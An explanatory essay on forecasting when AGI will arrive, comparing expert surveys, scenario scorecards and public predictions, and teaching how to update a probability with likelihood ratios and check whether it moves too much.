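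The researchers had already been moving their dates earlier. AI Impacts called its results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The survey is also better designed than most. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 round, kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and paid participants. About 15% replied. Even so, AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The respondents are experts in AI, but few have any practice in forecasting it.

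### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts also randomly assigns its survey respondents different versions of the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer gave even odds by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined answer gave even odds by 2116.

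An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for "every occupation" should be no later than the date for "every task". Respondents were randomly assigned to one version of the question, so differences between the two groups can't explain a gap of 69 years, and neither date should be quoted without the other. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of things computers already do, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and priests.

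Survey results also depend on how the questions are asked and how the answers are combined. AI Impacts asks some people for the probability of an event by given years, and others for the years by which it reaches given probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine the curves, and that both steps call for judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 75%. The median is 10% and the average is 30%, and a journalist could accurately report either.

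Some questions bundle several events. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its panel, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, shrinks years of research to days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. Someone who expects AI to surpass every software engineer but write mediocre novels has no obvious answer. One reader argued in the comments on the announcement that the institute had misreported the result.

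Surveys are safest to use for tracking answers to the same question over time. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical since 2016 for this purpose. If the wording adds thirty years to everyone's forecast, it should add about as much in each survey, so changes between surveys still show whether researchers have changed their minds.

### How fast reality has followed "AI 2027"

A detailed scenario can also be scored. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. These statements are consistent, because someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2028.

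The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. The group was grading its own predictions, and the result depends on how they are combined. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%, but almost half of those predictions were about computing power, which had grown nearly on schedule.

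Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The gap has since widened. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

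By October the estimate Todd cites had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The later estimate leaves out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress was slow, so the rise doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up. At a constant 70–90%, events the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would happen between about March and October of that year. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, which is a reason not to dismiss it as science fiction, although its boldest predictions are not due yet.

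METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic surprised the scenario's own writers in November. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, which gives a speed-up from AI of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%.

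They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They call METR's report the biggest reason for the change, so much of the change depends on one estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure METR got when it included other companies' models, AI's contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.3.

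### Bold public predictions

Forecasting tournaments score everyone who takes part, but most people hear the predictions that get repeated. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor collected notable public predictions about 2025, and nine of the twelve she graded had expected too much of AI. Those nine included a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025 and a forecast that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

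Taylor warns that she used a convenience sample and that people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect AI to be impressive. This explains most of the conflict between her results and those of the tournaments. The typical forecaster underestimated AI progress, while the typical prediction striking enough to repeat overestimated it, so a reader can consistently discount viral predictions and adjust a survey's median toward faster progress.

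The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades all of its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Grading every prediction is more honest than most commentary, but the report didn't state probabilities, so readers can't judge whether 48% is a good score without knowing how likely the predictions were to come true.

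### The sceptics' own predictions

Sceptics' predictions have had mixed results too. One failure came when Marcus called Eric Schmidt's mathematics forecast "pure fantasy". Taylor quotes Schmidt as saying in 2025 that "world-class mathematicians" based on AI were likely to emerge within a year. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, and the Navier–Stokes result followed in September. Marcus could fairly say that a world-class mathematician also chooses good problems and explains the answers, which AI still did poorly that summer. But by calling the forecast "fantasy" he gave it almost no chance of coming true, and Schmidt was at most a few months early.

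Marcus did better on a wider set of abilities. His bet with Miles Brundage covers ten tasks drawn from challenges he had set earlier, which the two sort by difficulty in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*. Ordinary adults can do four of them: following a new film, following a new novel, writing a short biography without inventing facts, and picking up an unfamiliar video game. Writing sound legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code require an expert. The last four would stretch the most capable people alive: writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

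Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor marked this prediction correct, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four of the ten.

For Brundage to win, AI must do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, including at least two of the four hardest. After the Riemann proof, the task of formalising proofs looks within reach, although it requires success on 20 papers out of 20. Judges will have to decide whether any of 2026's mathematics counts as a Nobel-level discovery made "with little or no human involvement". The books and screenplays look furthest away. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, whereas Brundage's stake, taken at face value, implied that Marcus had less than a 10% chance.

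The prediction in the title of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* can't be scored for three more years. The post's description of progress in April 2025 as "pretty slow and incremental" has held up poorly, because scores on ARC-AGI-2, the test its author chose, rose quickly and the best is now 95.8%. A reader suggested at the time that models might jump to very high scores within a generation or two. The post also cited superforecasters' long timelines as a reason to expect AGI late, but superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI over the following year.

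The sceptic had also named a harder test, whether AI could replace people in several kinds of job that nobody can reduce to written instructions. Fable 5.2's score of 41% on the Remote Labor Index is progress towards that, but well short of replacing the freelancers. The sceptic was wrong about how fast AI would progress on puzzles but may still be right about 2030.

### Where caution did well

Forecasters who expected little change in the economy were right. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. By October 2026 AI had not greatly affected GDP or employment. This is only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because people who expected it in 2030 and people who expected it in 2060 mostly made the same forecast about the economy.

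Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some had predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and fears about safety to alarm people. Epoch AI suspects that respondents did worse on questions like this partly because they had less data to extrapolate. It also quotes Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Revenue is an exception, since it grew faster than either group predicted.

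The results so far of ten forecasts for 2026 show the same unevenness in AI's abilities. In January, Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) listed an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. It gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. By mid-August AI had finished Pokémon, had solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. AI had not planned a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody could find a documented case of it organising a child's birthday party from start to finish.

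The author judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. The probabilities have held up better than that suggests. If they were well calibrated, AI would complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by December. By August it had completed roughly three of the easier tasks and one harder one, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, although people doubted that it could write the paper. The author also points out that tasks which are easy to specify, and so easy to score, are disproportionately easy for AI. That bias affects every exercise in this section, because forecasting questions need clear answers.

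### What a good short-term record says about AGI

The people who forecast benchmarks best disagree about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on the questions that had come due and beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers at everything by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 39% of the time.

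Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, whereas Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. Epoch AI attributes the gap mainly to a disagreement over how much benchmarks reveal about the ability to do real work. Two people who disagree on this could correctly make the same forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and still differ by twenty years on when AGI will arrive.

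A group's accuracy can still justify giving its forecasts somewhat more weight. The 2022 tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%. If the AI results favour the experts by a ratio of 4, the weights become 80% and 20%, and the forecast rises to 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1% = 7.4%. Even the implausible ratio of 65 would raise it to only 8.9%. A weighted average can't exceed the higher of the two forecasts, so a forecast above 9% would need a direct argument about AGI, such as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

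Adjusting superforecasters' current forecasts for their excessive caution in 2022 would correct for the same errors twice, because their views have since changed. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. They now expect an eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than the experts do.

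As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts can't have a track record on AGI itself. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030, and the results will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. Until then, the Forecasting Research Institute could use an answer it already has, by comparing the AGI dates given by the quarter of its experts who put a Millennium problem at 81% or more with those given by the quarter who put it at 30% or less.

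## How to combine the evidence and check the forecast's movement

Anyone who follows AI closely meets several kinds of evidence in a typical month and has to turn them into one forecast. This takes seven steps:

1. Write the forecast down as a probability, with a definition of AGI and a date.
2. Name some results that would change it, and decide by how much.
3. Log each new piece of evidence with its date and original source.
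4. Give it a likelihood ratio.
5. Remove anything counted twice.
6. Multiply the odds by the remaining ratios and record the new forecast.
7. Score the named results as they come due, and the forecast itself when its date arrives.

Even careful forecasters sometimes skip the first step. The 2026 edition of the State of AI Report ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". The prediction comes with no definition of AGI and no conditions to check, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it a year from now. The report's grading is normally strict. A prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, and by that standard only two of the previous year's ten predictions fully came true.

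### Deciding in advance what would count

A pilot study from August 2025 is a good model for the second step. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The forecasters then answered again, supposing that AI had achieved various results, such as outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

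| Median chance of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing nothing | 20% | 8% |
| Supposing AI wins at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Implied likelihood ratio | 1.03 | 2.5 |

The two groups started 12 points apart, and this one result would bring them within three points of each other, so it is worth finding out whether AI can do such projects. The exact ratios mean little with so few participants, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile.

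Both groups thought a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, would hardly change their minds, because many already expected one by 2027. Failure to reach that score could still have been informative. If a forecaster had given the score a 95% chance with a speed-up and an 80% chance without one, success would have had a likelihood ratio of only 1.19, but failure would have had a ratio of 0.25.

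Such answers must also be consistent with conservation of expected evidence. A superforecaster who is at 8% now and would move to 18% after a win can't give the win more than a 44% chance (8 ÷ 18).

Some disagreements would remain after any result on the list. The experts' median estimates for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed a threefold or even tenfold speed-up, but the gap did not close.

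Sceptics can name results in advance too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will have clearly failed by the middle of 2027. It also predicts that by early 2027 AI will probably make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast, and will probably succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. These two predictions are more useful than the predicted failure, because nearly every timeline allows for no AGI in early 2027. The prediction about full-day tasks may prove too high, since in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most of their much shorter research tasks unaided.

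### One month of evidence

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AGI, as the expert panel defines it, will arrive by the end of 2039. In one month she logs five items. The ratios are illustrative.

| Item | Ratio | Reason | Forecast so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product video | 1.04 | The company chose it from an unknown number of attempts | 20.6% |
| Funding round | 1.0 | Her forecast already assumed that spending would grow | 20.6% |
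| Company leader's date for AGI | 1.05 | He would probably have given it anyway | 21.4% |
| Benchmark record | 1.15 | Failures counted, but the tasks are narrow | 23.9% |
| Machine-checked proof | 1.3 | Nobody could have staged it, but it covers one field | 29.0% |

In odds, the calculation is

0.25 × 1.04 × 1.0 × 1.05 × 1.15 × 1.3 = 0.408

which is a probability of 29%. However, multiplying the ratios assumes that the five items are independent once we know whether AGI will arrive by 2039. If one new model both set the benchmark record and found the proof, the two results reflect the same underlying gain. Counting them once, at 1.3, gives odds of 0.355 and a forecast of 26%.

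A small model shows why the second result adds so little. Suppose she gives a company a 60% chance of having made a large gain in reasoning if AGI will arrive by 2039, and a 45% chance if it won't. The record and the proof each have a 90% chance of appearing if the company has made the gain and a 10% chance if it hasn't.

One result alone: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 0.58 ÷ 0.46 = 1.26

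Both results: (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01) ÷ (0.45 × 0.81 + 0.55 × 0.01) = 0.49 ÷ 0.37 = 1.32

Multiplying 1.26 by itself would give 1.59, which is too high. Even if she were certain that the company had made the gain, the ratio would be only 0.6 ÷ 0.45 = 1.33. She is nearly sure of the gain after the first result, so the second mostly confirms what she already believes.

The overlap is often only partial. She should then ask how much more likely the benchmark record is if AGI is near than if it isn't, given that she already knows about the proof. If the record is 1.05 times as likely, her forecast comes to 27%.

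### Other ways to count twice

Other people's forecasts often rest on evidence a forecaster has already logged. For example, Lifland and colleagues based their November revision largely on METR's report on Anthropic, so a forecaster who logs both at full weight counts METR's evidence twice. She should count the revision only for what it added, such as the argument that a 1.7-fold speed-up of all AI progress matters much more than making staff 1.7 times as productive.

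Agreement between several methods can mislead in the same way. Two of the extrapolations in that November post rely on staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, so if staff overestimate, both will give dates that are too early. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had forecast automated coding from METR's time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same date. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, which makes the agreement more credible, but he guessed all of them himself. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people who had never discussed AI with one another had each guessed the inputs for one method.

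A forecaster can also check her ratios by extending them over a year. With the double count removed, the month above has a combined ratio of 1.42, and twelve such months would multiply her odds by about 67, taking her from 20% to 94%. If she already expects a year of videos, records and proofs like these, either her forecast should be far above 20% today or, more likely, her ratios are too high. She may also be leaving out named results that failed to appear when she expected them, which belong in the log with ratios below 1.

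### The same month for a sceptic and a believer

Two people can log the same five items and reach very different forecasts.

| Item | Sceptic | Forecaster above | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product video | 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| Funding round | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| Leader's date | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Benchmark record and proof, counted once | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Combined ratio | 1.1 | 1.42 | 3.0 |
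| Forecast, starting from 20% | 22% | 26% | 43% |

The sceptic may accept that the results are real but think, like some of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, that benchmarks are a poor proxy for AGI. The believer thinks that whatever improves mathematics will soon improve other work. She also trusts the leader's date more, because Todd found that company leaders have recently been only a little too optimistic.

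AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a good reason not to set the likelihood ratio for insiders' predictions at exactly 1. If nobody at the AI companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be a strong reason to doubt it would happen, so some insiders expecting it must be slight evidence that it will happen.

A sceptic and a believer rarely start from the same forecast. If he starts at 5% and she starts at 50%, then after the same month's evidence he moves to 5.5% and she moves to 75%. The gap between them grows from 45 points to almost 70, although both did the arithmetic correctly. The table shows that most of their disagreement is about the proof and the benchmark, so they would learn more from testing the new model on other kinds of work than from arguing about the video.

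### Checking for too much movement

Nobody can yet check an AGI forecast against the outcome, but we can check whether the forecast has moved too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that when people update correctly, the amount their beliefs move matches, on average, the amount their uncertainty falls.

They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If p is today's forecast and p′ is next month's, conservation of expected evidence requires the average of p′ to equal p. It follows that

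average of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′)

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Once the answer is known, no uncertainty remains, so total movement up to that point should average p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance that two coin tosses both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so the movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

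For a forecast that starts at 20%, total movement should average 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 50% after an exciting launch, back to 20% after a disappointing one, and up to 50% again. Each swing adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.27, and learning the answer will add another 0.25. Her uncertainty has also risen from 0.16 to 0.25.

This is a warning sign but not proof of a mistake, because 0.16 is an average and a single series can exceed it by chance. A bound in the paper implies that a correct forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.2 in total. Passing that limit would take 25 swings between 20% and 50%. The bound is conservative, and the test works much better on someone who has recorded forecasts for many questions.

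A single series of forecasts can't show that someone moves too little. Suppose a forecaster's 20% falls steadily to zero over the 13 years to the end of 2039 because AGI never arrives. Her total movement is only about 0.003, far below the average of 0.16, but she may have done everything right, because the average includes the cases in which AGI arrives and her forecast jumps to 100%.

The test also needs the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2039. A probability has to stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far it can reasonably move. A median year has no such limits, so the test doesn't work for it. This is another reason to log a probability as well as a year.

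Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people. The forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

### Small steps

Most good forecasters revise their forecasts often and by small amounts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people in a four-year geopolitical tournament with 481 questions. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. People who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, while those who made large, infrequent ones averaged 0.43.

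The evidence does not support shrinking revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions up to 30% smaller, the final scores got as much as 4% worse. Making revisions 20–30% larger improved the scores slightly. Forecasters who made small revisions had usually made better forecasts to begin with, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than others but became more accurate as they took in news.

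People who often re-entered the same number scored somewhat worse, even though they had returned to the question. A forecaster who writes "still 20%" every month may not be weighing anything new.

Forecasters moved more than the test allows, yet most would have done better with slightly larger revisions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may explain this apparent conflict. In an experiment and in betting and financial markets, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. For AI, this would mean overreacting to videos and leaders' promises and underreacting to a result that hardly anyone expected.

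The tournament is an imperfect guide to forecasting AGI. Half of its questions closed within about 81 days, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in fields where large shifts are far more common. A large revision may be correct when METR's estimate of research speed contradicts a forecaster's model.

### How timelines have moved since 2022

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project are among the few people who have published enough dated forecasts for outsiders to follow how their views changed. The table gives the year by which each thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. The forecasts up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the two announced in April. They now define AGI as AI at least as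 good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some of the older forecasts used other definitions.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

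Many other forecasters followed a similar path. Their dates mostly moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 the Metaculus community, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, though Todd moved his earlier. Nearly all the well-known forecasters who published revisions in early 2026 moved their dates earlier. These forecasters read the same reports and watch the same charts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

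The reasons they gave vary in quality. In 2022, Lifland moved his forecast earlier because he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In July 2025, he moved it later after correcting errors in his model and learning that AI had slowed some programmers down. Those reasons make good log entries. But he kept no record of why he moved it from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Spending time with them didn't justify a ratio above 1, though their arguments might have.

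In April 2026 both men also brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence was that METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

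Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total change. Opus 4.6 had already affected his estimate of the trend, so a reader who gave each of his reasons its own ratio would count the same model more than once. He may still have been right to let it affect both estimates, since how fast AI improves and how much improvement is needed are separate questions.

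Newspapers exaggerated the earlier shift towards later dates. Several compared the authors' previous most likely year, 2027, with their new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved only from 2028 to about 2030. A log should always record whether a number is a most likely year or a median.

Moving a forecast later and then earlier again is not in itself a sign of overreaction. Suppose Kokotajlo gave AGI by the end of 2030 a 70% chance in early 2025, 50% in January 2026 and 80% in late 2026. His published median for January 2026 implies the 50%, but the other two figures are invented. The squared changes would be 0.04 and 0.09, and their total of 0.13 is unremarkable for a forecast that began with an uncertainty of 0.21. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should narrow the uncertainty on average but could easily widen it, and Augenblick and Rabin's result implies the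 same.

The expert panel's forecasts moved much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 of its experts and superforecasters in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

These small changes in the averages hide larger changes by individual panellists. About 15% raised their estimates by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, so many of the changes cancelled out. Readers therefore can't tell from the average alone how many panellists changed their minds.

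### What overreaction and stubbornness look like in a log

A forecaster who overreacts usually makes large moves, often after a launch or a frightening speech, and later reverses them. She can review each large move and ask whether she would give the evidence the same likelihood ratio today. If her forecast returned to where it started without any new evidence against AGI, the original ratio was too high.

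Stubbornness is harder to see, because a forecast that barely moves may be right. It is clearest when a result the forecaster named in advance arrives and she doesn't make the change she promised. She might say the test was never a good one, or tighten her definition of AGI. Either can be reasonable, but she should log it as a change to the question and record what her forecast would have been under the old terms.

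Comparing the ratios with the forecast can also show when a forecaster is being stubborn. If her ratios for the month multiply to 1.42 and she started at 20%, her forecast should now be 26%. If she writes 21% instead, she either doesn't believe her ratios or is refusing to follow them.

A forecaster can also check her forecast by scoring the results she named. Suppose she gave ten separate results a 20% chance each and six of them happened. If the results were independent and her estimates were right, six or more would happen less than 1% of the time, so she has probably been expecting too little of AI. One surprise is much weaker evidence. Lifland and colleagues' model had given the recent speed-up less than a 4% chance, but anyone who gives 25 events a 4% chance each should expect about one to happen. They were still right to look for faults in the model, because the result concerned the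 main thing it was built to forecast.

A forecaster can make both mistakes, and they may cancel out in the total movement, so she should review her weak and strong evidence separately. If a year of videos and promises has moved her forecast further than the year's best measurements have, she should lower the ratios for the videos and promises and reconsider whether the ratios for the measurements are too close to 1.
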